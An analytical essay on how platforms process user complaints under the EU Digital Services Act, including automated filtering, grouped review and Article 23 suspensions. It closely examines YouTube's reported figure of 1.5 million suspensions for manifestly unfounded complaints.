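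Finding 10 people helps only those 10 unless someone looks for what they have in common. If seven of them wrote in Portuguese, the filter may handle that language badly, and reviewers can reread every Portuguese complaint it discarded. If there are 3,000 of these, rereading them takes 250 hours and might find about 350 of the 500 people, though that estimate is rough because it rests on seven cases. If the 10 have nothing in common, the company has to loosen the filter or knowingly accept missing the others.

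A company can also let software sort complaints without letting it reject any, so that a person still decides every complaint. Much junk is repetitive, so suppose 60,000 of the 80,000 are copies of 200 messages. A reviewer who decides each group once needs about 17 hours for them. The remaining 20,000 take 1,667 hours, as do the 20,000 that the filter ranked highest. The total is about 3,350 hours, less than half of what reading every complaint separately would take.

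Grouping similar messages can mislead reviewers, because honest people send them too. Hundreds of Discord users could have written that the company had banned them over a picture of a chessboard. A reviewer who mistook these messages for spam would have dismissed the best evidence of the bug. Reviewers should therefore check several accounts from each group before deciding, and split the group if the facts differ.

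Article 20(6) of the DSA bans solely automated decisions on complaints, so a large platform in the EU probably can't let software discard them at all.

### Penalties for people who complain too much

Under Article 23 of the DSA, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, a platform must suspend processing complaints from people who "frequently submit" manifestly unfounded ones. It must warn them first, judge each case individually and limit the suspension to a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

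The act's preamble sets a demanding standard, under which a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could tell that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. Losing an appeal is not misuse, and the European Commission's count shows that platforms have upheld about 70% of the decisions that EU users appealed.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* concludes that platforms suspend far more people for manifestly unfounded complaints, or appeals, than for manifestly unfounded notices, which are reports asking a platform to remove something illegal. It counts 1,654,304 suspensions for such complaints in the second half of 2025, 1,516,915 of them at YouTube, and only 438 for such notices.

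False notices may be common even though the number for notices is small. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit both the American copyright takedown system and the DSA. If platforms really had barred 1.5 million people from appealing while barring few of those who make false accusations, they would be punishing the wrong group.

But the YouTube figure probably doesn't count people. In its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, Google says YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain and so had no such suspensions to report. A separate table lists 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube, counting appeals rather than advertisers. When a company gives no overall total, the compilation adds together the figures for a service and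 its advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube filed separate data for advertisements in three sections of its report for the second half of the year.

The number of complaints supports the same conclusion. Article 23 applies only to people who complain frequently. If 1.5 million people had each sent five complaints, they would have sent about 7.6 million, but YouTube reported only 7.0 million complaints from everyone. This isn't proof, because YouTube may have started to suspend users in July 2025 or changed how it counts. Still, suspended appeals about advertisements are the most likely explanation for most of the 1.5 million.

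If that is right, the figure can't be used to show that YouTube rejects so many complaints because of 1.5 million serial complainers. It also doesn't quite match the legal duty, which the European Commission describes as reporting suspensions imposed on users.

YouTube's figures for two consecutive half-years, which include advertisements, give some evidence on whether Google was right to suspend so many appeals.

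| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2.2 million | 7.0 million |
| Decisions reversed | 0.9 million (40%) | 0.7 million (9.6%) |
| Suspended as manifestly unfounded | 114,362 appeals | 1,516,915, probably appeals |

Heavy abuse is one possible explanation. Complaints more than tripled while successful ones declined, as would happen if scammers began using software to appeal every rejected ad. The number of suspensions grew 13-fold, and a company facing abuse on that scale would have to respond.

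Alternatively, Google may have penalised too many people. When it suspends someone for unfounded complaints, it closes their later complaints without assessing them, so those complaints can't succeed. Its help page for advertisers says it will stop processing certain appeals if it has "indications" of possible misuse, until the advertiser contacts customer support. The page doesn't mention a prior warning or an end date, both of which Article 23 requires in some form. Many advertisers also had good cases, since Google reversed 36% of the decisions it reviewed about YouTube advertisements in the first half of 2025.

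Poor explanations can also make honest people look like abusers. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a 2025 complaint under the DSA that users often can't tell why a platform acted against them and so can do little to dispute a mistake. An advertiser who doesn't know what is wrong with an ad will guess, change something and appeal again. After several wrong guesses, she has a long record of failed appeals.

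The suspensions can't account for most of the fall in YouTube's reversal rate. If the 1.5 million suspended appeals are among the 7.0 million complaints, leaving them out raises the rate only from 9.6% to about 12%, far below the earlier 40%. Either the other complaints were much weaker than before, or Google's reviewers became stricter, or the two reports count differently. The last is a real possibility because the EU's standard reporting format took effect on 1 July 2025, between the two periods.

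Abuse probably explains most of the suspended appeals, since complaints grew quickly without any more of them succeeding. But if even 2% of 1.5 million suspended appeals were justified, Google refused to consider about 30,000 good ones. Google could estimate that share by having people decide 2,000 randomly chosen suspended appeals, which would take about 167 hours at five minutes each. It could also publish how many advertisers the suspensions affected and how long they lasted.
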